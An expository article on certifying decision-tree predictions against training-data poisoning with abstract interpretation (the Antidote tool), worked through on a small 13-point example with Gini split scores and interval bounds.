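# Abstract interpretation of decision-tree learning over poisoned training sets

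## Decision trees, poisoned data and abstract interpretation

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a number is at most 10, until it reaches a label. A learning program builds the tree from a training set of labeled examples. If an attacker has added examples to the set, the program may build a different tree, which may assign different labels.

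*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced Antidote, a tool that tries to prove that a decision tree's prediction for one particular input would have been the same without the attacker's examples. Antidote uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving facts about every possible run of a program without carrying out each one. Here the program is the tree learner, and each run starts from a different training set.

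### Growing a tree greedily

Tree learning of this kind goes back to AID, a regression method that Morgan and Sonquist published in 1963. According to *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), two of the most popular algorithms since then are CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984) and ID3 (1986), whose successor is C4.5. All of them work from the top down. The learner starts with the whole training set, finds the single test that best separates the labels, splits the points by their answers to it, and repeats the process on each part. This approach is greedy because the learner chooses each test for its immediate effect and never revises a choice. Finding the best tree overall is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to *Decision Trees*, the user guide to scikit-learn's widely used implementation of CART, so practical learners choose tests greedily.

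Drews and colleagues explain their method on a set of 13 points, small enough to check by hand. Each point has one numerical feature, x, and a label, white or black. The feature values are 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black, and the other seven are white.

The learner may use any test of the form x ≤ c, where c is a whole number. There are infinitely many of these, but most are duplicates. For example, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 5 divide the set identically because no point lies at 5. If we leave out duplicates and tests that put all the points on one side, twelve tests remain.

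To choose among them, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group of points is. CART uses the Gini impurity. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the group, then

Gini impurity = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), summing over the classes.

This equals the chance that two points drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the points have the same label. With two classes, it peaks at 1/2 for an even mix.

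A test φ divides the training set T into the points that pass it, T_φ, and the points that fail it, T_¬φ. Its split score is the sum of the two impurities, each weighted by the number of points on that side:

score(T, φ) = |T_φ| · Gini(T_φ) + |T_¬φ| · Gini(T_¬φ).

The learner picks the test with the lowest score. (The version in scikit-learn divides the sum by the total number of points, which changes the numbers but not their order.)

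Take x ≤ 10. Nine points pass, seven white and two black, so the impurity on that side is 7/9 × 2/9 + 2/9 × 7/9 = 28/81. The four points that fail are all black and contribute nothing. The score is 9 × 28/81, or about 3.11. For x ≤ 11, the passing side gains a black point and becomes a group of ten with seven white and three black. Its impurity is 0.42 and the score is 4.2. The same arithmetic for all twelve tests gives:

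| Test | Passing side (white, black) | Failing side (white, black) | Split score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0, 1 | 7, 5 | 5.83 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1, 1 | 6, 5 | 6.45 |
| x ≤ 2 | 2, 1 | 5, 5 | 6.33 |
| x ≤ 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 5 | 5.94 |
| x ≤ 4 | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 6.40 |
| x ≤ 7 | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 6.10 |
| x ≤ 8 | 5, 2 | 2, 4 | 5.52 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6, 2 | 1, 4 | 4.60 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7, 2 | 0, 4 | 3.11 |
| x ≤ 11 | 7, 3 | 0, 3 | 4.20 |
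| x ≤ 12 | 7, 4 | 0, 2 | 5.09 |
| x ≤ 13 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 | 5.83 |

So x ≤ 10 has the best score. Drews and colleagues report a score of about 3.2 for x ≤ 11, which looks like a mistake, since their own formula gives 4.2. With a score of 3.2 for x ≤ 11, x ≤ 10 would still be best, but its lead would be only 0.1, and the choice would look easy for an attacker to overturn. The real lead is about ten times that.

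If the learner may go only one level deep, it stops here, and each side becomes a leaf. A leaf predicts the majority label among its training points. An input of 5 passes the test and falls in the leaf with seven white points and two black ones, so the tree labels it white, with a class share of 7/9. An input of 18 fails the test, and the tree labels it black. If a second level is allowed, the learner repeats the procedure on the nine points at or below 10. The best test there is x ≤ 0, with a score of 1.75, which splits off the black point at 0. The points above 10 need no further test because they all have the same label. The recursion ends when a group has only one label, when no test divides it, or when the tree reaches a depth the user set in advance.

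Apart from ties, this procedure is deterministic, so the same training set always produces the same tree. Drews and colleagues give this as one reason for starting with trees, since many other learners use random steps that would complicate a proof. Drews and colleagues let the learner break ties either way, whether between tests or between labels at a leaf, so a proof must cover both outcomes.

### Poisoned data and unstable trees

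Data poisoning means tampering with a training set to change what the resulting model predicts. An attacker needs only a way to add data, not access to the model or the computer it runs on. Many training sets are vulnerable because their owners gather data from crowdworkers or online repositories. Drews and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers poison training data by adding malicious points for a malware detector or a small number of images for a facial recognition system.

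An attacker can also poison a training set by corrupting its labels. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) describes an attacker who gives low ratings to chosen products in a public catalogue to manipulate a recommender system, and another who opens a rogue mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail to mislead a filter that learns from user reports. The paper's attacker wants to lower the accuracy of the whole tree. Antidote addresses the narrower question of whether tampering could have changed the tree's prediction for one given input, and in its basic form it assumes that the attacker only added training points.

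Decision trees are a natural place to worry about this because, as statisticians have known for decades, small changes in the data can produce very different trees. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. He classed CART, the tree-learning method he had helped to invent, as unstable. Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest training points, was one of the few well-known stable procedures. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that many different trees fit the same data about equally well, so a slight change in the data can move the learner to a very different one. In their example, a hospital retrains its model as patient records accumulate and finds that the tree its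 physicians had learned to read has changed notably.

Greedy learning makes matters worse because each choice depends on the earlier ones. If the first test changes, the points split differently, and the learner has to choose again at every node below it. In the 13-point set, removing a few points can change the first test. If the points at 12, 13 and 14 are removed, x ≤ 10 still scores 3.11, but x ≤ 0 now ties with it because only seven white points and two black ones fail that test. The learner then labels an input of 12 black if it keeps x ≤ 10 and white if it switches to x ≤ 0. If the point at 11 is removed too, x ≤ 0 wins outright and the learner labels 12 white.

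All of these trees, however, classify the input 5 as white. Bertsimas and Digalakis distinguish structural stability, which concerns a tree's shape, from semantic stability, which concerns its predictions, and a tree's shape can change while most of its predictions stay the same. The question Antidote addresses is therefore worth asking, because even an unstable learner may make many individual predictions that no small amount of tampering could change.

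When two tests have nearly equal gain, a few points can decide which one a tree learner picks. Bressan, Damay and Sozio (2022) ran into this problem in *Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees* while designing an algorithm that keeps a tree up to date as points are added and removed. They use the Gini gain of a split, which is the impurity of the group before the split minus the average impurity after it. In a set of N points, the gains of the best and second-best splits may differ by only about 1/N. A number of insertions or deletions that does not grow with N can then swap the two, which may force the algorithm to rebuild the entire tree.

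Conversely, they prove that adding or deleting a fraction δ of the points changes the gain of any one split by at most 12δ. The gains of two splits can move towards each other, so the best split is safe if it leads by more than 24δ. This bound is too loose to be much use against poisoning. For 10 deletions from 1,000 points, 24δ is 0.24, while the largest possible gain with two classes is 0.5. For two deletions from the 13-point set, 24δ is about 3.7, which is larger than any possible lead. The actual lead of x ≤ 10 there, on the same scale, is 0.08. Bressan and colleagues wanted the bound for an analysis of running time, where constant factors matter little. A guarantee about one prediction requires the actual counts of points on each side of each test.

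The danger also grows with depth. The learner chooses the root test using every training point, so one changed label seldom affects it, as Calzavara and colleagues argue. Each node further down has fewer points, so a single label is more likely to change the choice of test. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) similarly observes that the lower structure of a deep tree depends on less and less data, and so varies with the sample.

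Breiman's remedy was to perturb the data many times and average the resulting models. Random forests, which train many trees and combine their votes, draw heavily on this idea, though a forest lacks the single readable tree that made decision-tree learning attractive. Antidote instead leaves the learner unchanged and tries to determine which of its predictions are safe.

### Computing with many values at once

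Proving that tampering could not have changed a prediction requires accounting for every training set the learner might have received, so trying a few of them is not enough. As Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, testing examines only some of a program's possible runs and may miss one that goes wrong. Abstract interpretation calculates with a superset of the possible runs, so if nothing in the superset goes wrong, no real run does. Cousot and Cousot (1977) gave the general theory in *Abstract interpretation*, and that theory brought together several program-analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated.

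For numbers, the simplest superset is an interval. Suppose a program adds some x between 2 and 4 to some y between 1 and 3. The sum lies in [2 + 1, 4 + 3] = [3, 7]. Two additions replace infinitely many, and the interval is exact because every number from 3 to 7 is the sum of some permitted pair.

With products, the computed interval can be wider than the range of true values. Suppose the program computes x × (10 − x), again with x in [2, 4]. The second factor lies in [6, 8]. Multiplying two intervals means taking the smallest and largest products of their endpoints, here 2 × 6 = 12 and 4 × 8 = 32, so the result is [12, 32]. The true values only run from 16 (at x = 2) to 24 (at x = 4). To get 12, x would have to be 2 in the first factor and 4 in the second. The calculation includes this impossible combination because the interval [6, 8] contains no information about its dependence on the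 same x.

In abstract interpretation, the interval [2, 4] in this example is called an abstract object. Its concretization, written γ([2, 4]), is the set of ordinary values it stands for, here all the numbers from 2 to 4. Abstraction goes the other way, from a set of values to an abstract object. For example, it turns the set {0.2, 0.4, 0.6} into the interval [0.2, 0.6]. Concretizing that interval gives more than the original three numbers, because it also contains numbers such as 0.3. An abstract domain is a kind of abstract object together with the operations on it.

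An abstract transformer, such as the endpoint rule for addition, is a version of an ordinary operation that acts on abstract objects. It is sound if it covers every result that the operation could give. If f is the operation and f# its transformer, this means that whenever a value v is in γ(a), the result f(v) is in γ(f#(a)). Both rules above are sound, although only the first gave an exact answer. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, because each transformer passes the next one an object that covers every value it might need to handle. An analyst can therefore replace the operations in a long algorithm one at a time.

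Programs also branch. Suppose the next line sets z to 1 if x ≤ 3 and to 6 otherwise. If x can be anywhere in [2, 4], either branch is possible, and the analysis has to continue with something that covers both. The join, written ⊔, takes two abstract objects and returns one that covers them, so [1, 1] ⊔ [6, 6] = [1, 6]. This interval contains 4, a value z never takes. Keeping the two cases separate would avoid this imprecision, but every later step would have to run once for each case, and further branches would multiply the cases. A tree learner reaches such a branch whenever tampering could change which test scores best.

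Because of losses like these, the analysis is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true statements. The interval [12, 32] proves that x × (10 − x) is always below 35, but not that it is always below 30, which is also true. Cousot calls it a false alarm when the analysis reports a possible violation that no real run produces. With poisoning, a false alarm is a prediction that tampering could not change but that the tool fails to prove safe. An unproved prediction may be vulnerable, or the intervals may just have been too wide.

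How much precision is lost depends partly on how the calculation is written. The expression 25 − (x − 5)² equals x × (10 − x) for every x, but in this form x − 5 lies in [−3, −1], its square in [1, 9], and the result in [16, 24], which is exact. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Albarghouthi, one of Antidote's creators, warns that a program can always be rewritten so that an abstract interpretation of it loses much precision. It also cautions that each new combination of domain and property may need custom operations. Nobody had built such operations for tree learning, so Drews and colleagues had to design a way to represent collections of training sets, as well as transformers for scoring and splitting them.

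### Too many training sets to try

Cousot explains that no automatic method can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because questions about their behavior are undecidable. The poisoning question is easier in principle because a finite training set has finitely many subsets. One could retrain the learner on each candidate subset and compare the answers, with no false alarms.

Suppose that an attacker may have contributed up to 2 of the 13 points, and that nobody knows which. The clean training set is what remains after removing the attacker's points. It could be the full set, one of 13 sets with one point missing, or one of 78 sets with two missing, for a total of 92 possibilities. A computer can quickly grow a small tree from each, and all 92 trees label the input 5 as white.

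With 1,000 points and up to 10 removals, there are about 10²³ possible training sets. Calzavara and colleagues face the same problem when designing an attack. There are about 2.634 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 labels out of 1,000 to flip, so their attacker uses a heuristic search. An attacker can stop at the first change that works, but a proof has to account for every candidate. Retraining on all of them at a million trees per second would take more than eight billion years.

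## Representing every possible clean training set

Antidote avoids this enumeration by computing with a short description of all the candidate training sets at once, which requires an exact definition of a candidate. Let T be the training set that the learner received, and suppose that an attacker contributed at most n of its points. This n is the poisoning budget. Drews and colleagues define the perturbed set of T as

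Δn(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

Here T \ T′ means the points of T that are missing from T′, so Δn(T) contains every training set made by deleting at most n points from T. One of these is the clean set, whichever points the attacker contributed. If there was no attack, the clean set is T itself, which Δn(T) also contains.

The number of candidates is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(|T|, i) for i from 0 to n, which gives the 92 sets counted earlier for 13 points and a budget of 2. (Drews and colleagues print the sum starting from i = 1, which leaves out T itself, but their own count of 92 includes it.)

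Write L(T) for the tree that the learner L builds from T, and L(T)(x) for the label that this tree gives to an input x. The prediction for x is robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δn(T).

This must hold no matter how the learner breaks ties. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for one input is robust at a stated budget.

In the running example, the one-level tree labels the input 18 black, and this prediction is robust for a budget of 2. Whichever two points we delete, the best split still separates the points up to 10 from those above 10. The prediction is not robust for a budget of 3, because deleting the points at 12, 13 and 14 produces the tie described earlier, and the learner may then label 18 white.

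### Reasoning backwards from the received data

This definition is based on what the clean data could have been, given the data the learner received. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses the same definition for k-nearest neighbours, which labels an input by a majority vote among the training points closest to it. The paper describes someone who has collected training data from sources that may be malicious, is confident that at most n points are bad, and wants to use the model anyway. This person can rely on a robust prediction as much as on a prediction from the clean data, because the two are the same. If some candidate clean set leads to a different label, the person discards the prediction.

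The definition can also fit cases without an attacker. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) point out in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* that deleting points also models a dataset whose owners collected too much data about one group, such as men. Their tool, Antidote-P, extends Antidote to added points and flipped labels.

Other research starts from clean data and examines what an attacker could do to it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the attacker sees a clean dataset and adds a chosen fraction of poisoned points, and the defender then discards outliers and trains on the rest. This gives an approximate upper bound on the model's error over all test data, but no guarantee about any one prediction. For example, with an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class, a classifier that tells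 handwritten ones from sevens has a certified error of at most 7%, even if the attacker adds 30% poisoned data.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also starts from clean data, but it certifies individual predictions. Suppose 8 of an input's 11 nearest neighbours vote for one label and 3 for another. At worst, each poisoned point switches one vote from the leading label to its rival. Two poisoned points leave a majority of 6 to 5, so the label survives, but three could reverse it. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's changes, every training step and the final prediction as a single optimization problem. The exact solution gives the worst possible attack, but so far they have found it only for small, linear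 models.

For trees, the backward question has the advantage of finitely many candidates. An attacker who may add two points to a clean set can give them any feature values, so with real-valued features there are infinitely many possible poisoned sets. If the attacker has already acted, the malicious points are in T, and we only have to consider which points to delete.

The backward direction also makes it safe to compute a certificate from poisoned data. If the attacker stayed within the budget and changed the label of x, then the clean set is in Δn(T) and gives x a different label. The prediction is therefore not robust, and a sound tool cannot certify it. The attacker may still be able to prevent certification.

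However, the certificate does not cover future contributions. If two points are added to T, the new training set is not in Δn(T) because it is larger than T. The owner of a trusted dataset who is concerned about new contributors needs a guarantee that covers additions. That guarantee may not help if the data is already poisoned, because the clean set is then smaller than T. Jia and colleagues handle both cases by counting additions, deletions and modifications together. Their distance between two datasets is symmetric, so a certificate computed from either dataset covers the other if they are close enough.

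### What a certificate guarantees

Each certificate covers one input, but certificates for several inputs can be combined because each holds for every training set in Δn(T). If Antidote certifies 40 predictions for the same T and n, then training on the clean data would have produced the same 40 predictions.

Failures to certify do not combine in this way. Jia and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can make a model misclassify either of two inputs, but not both with the same poisoned points. Neither input is safe when examined separately, yet any single attack leaves at least one of them correctly classified. The share of inputs without a certificate can therefore overstate the harm a single attack could do, even if the tool for certifying each input is perfect.

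A certificate also holds only for one learner, with a fixed depth limit and set of allowed tests. Certificates for trees with one level of splits no longer apply if the user allows a second. The restriction is tighter for neural networks. Sosnin and colleagues fix the initial parameters and the order of the training data, which are usually random, so their guarantees hold for one random seed.

The proof covers every candidate clean training set in Δn(T), so it holds however the attacker chose the malicious points. The attacker may have seen the clean data, the learner's code and the input x, and may have had unlimited computing power.

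The user has to assume a budget and cannot confirm its size from the data. Suppose the clean set in the running example consisted of the nine points up to 10, and the attacker added all four black points above it. A tree trained on the clean nine would split at x ≤ 0 and label the input 18 white. The tree trained on all 13 labels it black, so the attack succeeded. The black label is still robust for a budget of 2, and a certificate for that budget would be a correct proof. But the certificate would be useless, because the true clean set has four fewer points than T and so is not in Δ2(T). Meyer and colleagues note that their own tool has this limitation, since its proofs may not apply to the real situation if the user misdescribes how the data may have gone wrong.

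A certificate also does not show that a label is correct. In the 13-point set, the training point at 0 is black, but the one-level tree puts it on the mostly white side and labels it white. The trees from all 92 candidate sets do the same. The prediction is therefore robust, but it is wrong judging by the only training point at that value. The error here comes from the learner, which cannot isolate the point at 0 with a single split at 10, and removing malicious points would not fix it.

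Li and colleagues note that leaving correctness out of the definition is useful in practice because the true label of a new input is usually unknown. With labeled test data, researchers can measure correctness and robustness together. Jia and colleagues use certified accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy that any attack within the budget could cause. They find a lower bound for it by counting the test inputs whose predictions are both correct and provably unchanged.

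### Certifying an input that carries a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the trigger, but behaves normally on other images. A certificate for a clean image therefore doesn't protect against the attack, because the attack isn't meant to change that image's prediction.

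The input to certify is the image with the trigger in it. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* that if a model trained on clean data would classify the triggered image correctly, the certificate guarantees that the model trained on poisoned data does too, as long as the number of poisoned examples is within the certified limit. A trigger could mislead even a clean model, for instance by covering the part of the image that identifies the object, and the certificate would then guarantee only that the poisoned model makes the same mistake.

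The condition is usually easy to meet when the trigger is small. Liu and colleagues placed a white 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner of each test image. They tested bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. On the image dataset STL10, correct predictions could provably withstand an average of 70.3 poisoned examples for clean images and 69.9 for images with the patch.

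A defender who uses Antidote does not need to know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. The defender tries to certify the prediction for each input as it arrives, including any trigger. If the backdoor works and the attacker stayed within the budget, a tree trained on the clean training set would label a triggered input differently, so Antidote cannot certify the prediction.

### One pair for many training sets

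To run the learner on all of Δn(T) at once, Drews and colleagues represent it by the pair ⟨T, n⟩, which they call an abstract training set. Its concretization, the collection of ordinary training sets it stands for, is

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = Δn(T).

In the running example, the pair is a list of 13 points and the number 2, and it represents 92 training sets. For 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens and a budget of 50, the pair represents about 10¹⁴¹ training sets but takes up hardly more memory than the images. Antidote's operations change the list and the number without ever writing out the training sets.

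This representation is exact at the start of the analysis, but it cannot describe every collection of training sets exactly, because a single number does not record which points are suspect. Suppose that the points at 11, 12, 13 and 14 came from an unverified source, that at most two of them are malicious, and that all other points are trustworthy. There are then only 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 candidates for the clean set, but the smallest pair that covers them is still ⟨T, 2⟩, which represents 92 sets. Using this pair is sound, but the proof has to cover 81 training sets that could not have been the clean one.

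Some pairs cover others, and this gives them an order:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ if and only if T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ ≤ n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|.

The subtraction accounts for the deletions that turn T₂ into T₁. For example, let T₂ be the full set of 13 points and T₁ the nine points up to 10. Deleting four points from T₂ gives T₁, and a set in Δ2(T₁) may lack two more. So ⟨T₂, 6⟩ covers ⟨T₁, 2⟩, but ⟨T₂, 5⟩ does not.

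### Joining two abstract training sets

During the analysis, Antidote may find that the learner could have reached either of two abstract training sets, depending on which points were malicious. The join replaces them with one pair that covers both:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, n′⟩, where n′ = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁).

To see that the join is sound, take any training set S in γ(⟨T₁, n₁⟩). Every point of S is in T₁, and so in T₁ ∪ T₂. The points of the union that S lacks are either in T₂ but not in T₁, of which there are |T₂ \ T₁|, or in T₁ but not in S, of which there are at most n₁. S therefore lacks at most |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ points of the union, which is no more than n′, so S belongs to the concretization of the join. The same argument with the indices swapped covers the training sets in γ(⟨T₂, n₂⟩).

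Drews and colleagues illustrate the rule with two tiny sets:

⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ ⊔ ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 2⟩ = ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 3⟩.

The two expressions inside the maximum are 0 + 2 and 1 + 2, so the budget grows from 2 to 3. This increase is necessary because the pair ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ includes the empty set, and emptying a set of three points takes three deletions. The pair on the right stands for all eight subsets of {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and each of them already belonged to one of the two pairs on the left, so no precision is lost in this case.

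Joins of dissimilar sets lose precision. Suppose that the learner has either {x₁, x₂} or {x₃}, with a budget of 0 in both cases. The join is ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 2⟩, which stands for seven training sets, although only two were possible. No other formula for the join could do better, because any pair that covers both originals must contain all three points and allow two deletions to reach {x₃}. In general, the join is the smallest pair that covers both of its inputs, so the loss comes from describing them with one set of points and one number. This loss can make a proof fail when Antidote joins the results of very different splits.

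### Carrying the budget down a branch

When the learner splits its data with a test φ, Antidote needs an abstract training set for the points that pass. Write T_φ for the points of T that pass φ. The restriction of the pair to φ is

⟨T, n⟩_φ = ⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩.

The points that fail the test get the same treatment, with ¬φ in place of φ. The minimum caps each side's budget at the number of points on that side, since no more than that can be deleted. Otherwise each side keeps the whole budget, because the attacker had only n points in total but may have put them all on the same side.

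The restriction is sound because, for any T′ in Δn(T), every point missing from the passing side of T′ is also missing from T′ as a whole, so that side is missing at most n points. The restriction is also exact for one side on its own, because deleting any n points from that side and none from the other still gives a set in Δn(T). A smaller budget for that side would therefore leave out a possible clean set.

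The restriction loses the connection between the two sides. With a budget of 2, splitting the 13 points at x ≤ 10 gives one abstract training set with nine points and another with four, each with a budget of 2. The first represents 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 sets and the second 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. Combining these freely gives 46 × 11 = 506 pairs of sides, but only 92 come from real candidates. The others involve three or four deletions in total, which exceeds the budget. This matters when Antidote scores a test, since the score depends on both sides, but not when it tracks the training points along one input's path down the tree, since the input goes to only one side.

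A split leaves fewer points in each node, but the number of suspect points in a node can stay the same, so they can make up a larger share of its data. With 1,000 training points and a budget of 10, the poisoning rate is 1%. After an even split, a node has 500 points and still a budget of 10, so its effective rate is 2%. A second even split raises the rate to 4%, and a third to 8%. After seven even splits, a node has about eight points, fewer than the budget. The attacker could have contributed all of them, so the node's data cannot support a certificate for any label.

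An uneven split is worse for inputs that go to the smaller side, because the poisoning budget is a larger share of the data there. In the 13-point set, a budget of 2 is 15% of the data at the root. After the split at x ≤ 10, it is 22% of the nine points on the left and 50% of the four on the right.

Even a perfect tool would have to allow for these rates, because an attacker who wants to change one prediction has good reason to put every malicious point in the leaf that the input reaches. A backdoor attack does roughly this by making the poisoned training images resemble the triggered input. A negligible fraction of the whole dataset can therefore be a substantial fraction of a leaf. For example, 64 points are about 0.5% of the 13,007 images of ones and sevens, but if all 64 remain after four even splits, they are about 8% of the images left.

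## Bounding class proportions, impurity and split scores

To choose a test, the learner computes the share of each class on each side of a split, then the Gini impurity of each side, then the split score. Drews and colleagues replace each of these numbers with an interval that contains its value for every training set in γ(⟨T, n⟩). Each stage uses the intervals from the one before, so an interval that is too wide at the start makes the later ones wider still.

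### Class proportions

Suppose that cᵢ of the points in T have label i. Removing at most n points leaves between max(0, cᵢ − n) and cᵢ points with that label, in a set of between |T| − n and |T| points. The direct transformer divides one interval by the other:

share of class i = [max(0, cᵢ − n), cᵢ] / [|T| − n, |T|].

The lower end of the quotient is the smallest numerator over the largest denominator, and the upper end is the largest numerator over the smallest denominator. In the running example, seven of the nine points up to 10 are white and two are black. With a budget of 2, the white share lies in [5, 7] / [7, 9] = [5/9, 1] and the black share in [0, 2] / [7, 9] = [0, 2/7].

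The lower bound of 5/9 is too low. It would require five white points in a group of nine, but removing two white points leaves seven points in total, so the white share is 5/7. The error arises because the division treats the two counts as independent. For the same reason, the upper bound can exceed 1. With a budget of 1, the four black points above 10 get a black share of [3, 4] / [3, 4] = [3/4, 4/3], although every non-empty subset of them is entirely black.

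Drews and colleagues describe a better transformer in a footnote. A class share is an average: give each point an indicator of 1 if it has label i and 0 otherwise, and take the mean. Removing n points leaves m = |T| − n indicators. Their mean is lowest if they are the m smallest indicators and highest if they are the m largest, so the optimal interval is

share of class i = [mean of the m smallest indicators, mean of the m largest indicators].

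Removing fewer than n points cannot give a more extreme value, because adding the next-smallest indicator to the m smallest never lowers their mean. For the nine points and a budget of 2, m = 9 − 2 = 7. The seven smallest indicators for white are two 0s and five 1s, with a mean of 5/7, and the seven largest are all 1s. The white share therefore lies in [5/7, 1].

This difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. A leaf's label is safe if the lower bound on its share is above the upper bound on every other class's share. With a budget of 4, the direct transformer gives the nine points a white share of at least 3/9 and a black share of at most 2/5, so these bounds don't rule out a black majority. The optimal transformer gives a white share of at least 3/5 and a black share of at most 2/5, which proves that white stays in the majority.

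Antidote's implementation uses the optimal version, so the published experiments do too. This is easy to miss because the paper's main definition is the direct version, and Drews and colleagues left the footnote about the optimal one out of their later article in *Communications of the ACM*.

For Antidote-P, Meyer and colleagues give a closed formula for removals that agrees with the optimal interval when there are two classes. They prove that the interval is precise, meaning that some candidate training set attains each end. As printed, though, the formula is a little loose for three or more classes, because its upper end is computed by removing up to n points from each of the other classes instead of n in total. With ten points in each of three classes and a budget of 2, it gives a maximum share of 10/26, while the true maximum is 10/28. This does not affect soundness and is probably a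 slip, since the composite formula in their main text applies the limit to the total.

### Impurity and split score

For the remaining steps, Drews and colleagues keep the learner's formulas and replace each number with an interval. If ιᵢ is the interval for the share of class i, then

impurity = Σ ιᵢ × ([1, 1] − ιᵢ).

The size of a set also becomes an interval, [|T| − n, |T|]. The split score combines sizes and impurities as before. Each side's budget comes from the restriction to φ or ¬φ.

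With a budget of 1 and the optimal class shares, the passing side of x ≤ 10 has a white share of [6/8, 7/8] and a black share of [1/8, 2/8]. The white term of the impurity is [0.75, 0.875] × [0.125, 0.25] = [0.094, 0.219]. The black term has the same two factors in the other order, so the impurity is [0.1875, 0.4375]. The passing side has 8 or 9 points, so it contributes [8, 9] × [0.1875, 0.4375] = [1.5, 3.94] to the score. The failing side has only black points and contributes 0, so the score of x ≤ 10 is [1.5, 3.94].

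With the direct class shares, the same calculation gives [−0.44, 5.96]. The lower end is negative because of the impossible black share of 4/3 on the failing side. The optimal shares avoid this, but their interval of [1.5, 3.94] is still much wider than necessary. Only 14 training sets are possible, and they produce three different scores. The score is 1.75 if a black point at or below 10 is missing, 3 if a white point is missing, and 3.11 if a point above 10 is missing or nothing is. The exact range is therefore [1.75, 3.11].

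### Where the slack comes from

Part of the slack comes from within a single term p(1 − p), because interval arithmetic lets the two factors take values that cannot occur together, as with x × (10 − x) earlier. The upper end of the white term, 0.219, is 0.875 × 0.25, which requires a white share of 7/8 in one factor and 6/8 in the other. If both factors must use the same share, the term lies in [0.109, 0.1875], and the score of x ≤ 10 narrows to [1.75, 3.375].

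The lower end is now exact. The upper end is still too high because the calculation bounds a set's size and impurity separately. An impurity of 0.375 occurs only when a white point is missing, in which case the side has eight points and contributes 3, but the interval calculation multiplies 0.375 by nine. Deleting a white point raises the impurity from 0.346 to 0.375 but shrinks the set enough that the product falls.

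The arithmetic also doesn't require the class shares to add up to one. With two classes, this doesn't loosen the bounds further once each term is exact, because the white and black terms are then equal and peak together. With three classes, it can loosen them considerably. Take six points, two from each class, and a budget of 1. Each share lies in [1/5, 2/5]. Even with every p(1 − p) computed exactly, the impurity comes out as [0.48, 0.72]. The upper end would require all three classes to have a share of 2/5, for a total of 6/5. The true impurity is 0.667 if no point is missing and 0.64 if one is.

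The final source of imprecision is the budget, because the analysis allows up to n deletions on each side of the split instead of n in total. This has no effect on x ≤ 10, whose failing side is pure, but it does affect x ≤ 4, which has three white and two black points on its passing side and four of each on its failing side. With a budget of 1, the passing side can contribute as little as 1.5 to the score and the failing side as little as 3.43. These add up to 4.93, but reaching both takes two deletions. With only one, the score cannot fall below 5.5.

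The next table removes these sources of slack one after another, for a budget of 1:

| Calculation | Score of x ≤ 10 | Score of x ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic with optimal class shares | [1.50, 3.94] | [3.57, 8.97] |
| Also using the same share for p and 1 − p | [1.75, 3.38] | [4.93, 6.50] |
| Also matching each side's size to its impurity | [1.75, 3.11] | [4.93, 6.40] |
| Also sharing one budget between the sides (exact) | [1.75, 3.11] | [5.50, 6.40] |

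For x ≤ 4, Antidote would compute an interval six times as wide as the exact one. Most of the excess comes from the first source, the mismatch between p and 1 − p. The mixed groups in that split increase the excess because both ends of every share's interval are well away from 0 and 1.

### The exact range

Both papers stop at interval arithmetic, but the exact range follows from a short calculation. Let one side of a split have w white and b black points. Its impurity is 2 × w/(w + b) × b/(w + b), and multiplying by the size w + b gives

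size × Gini = 2wb / (w + b).

This is the harmonic mean of w and b. For positive counts it equals 2 / (1/w + 1/b), so it never falls when either count grows. Deleting points therefore cannot raise either side's contribution. A test's highest score over Δn(T) is its score on T, so computing the upper bound requires no interval arithmetic. For the test x ≤ 10, the upper bound is 28/9, or about 3.11, whatever the budget.

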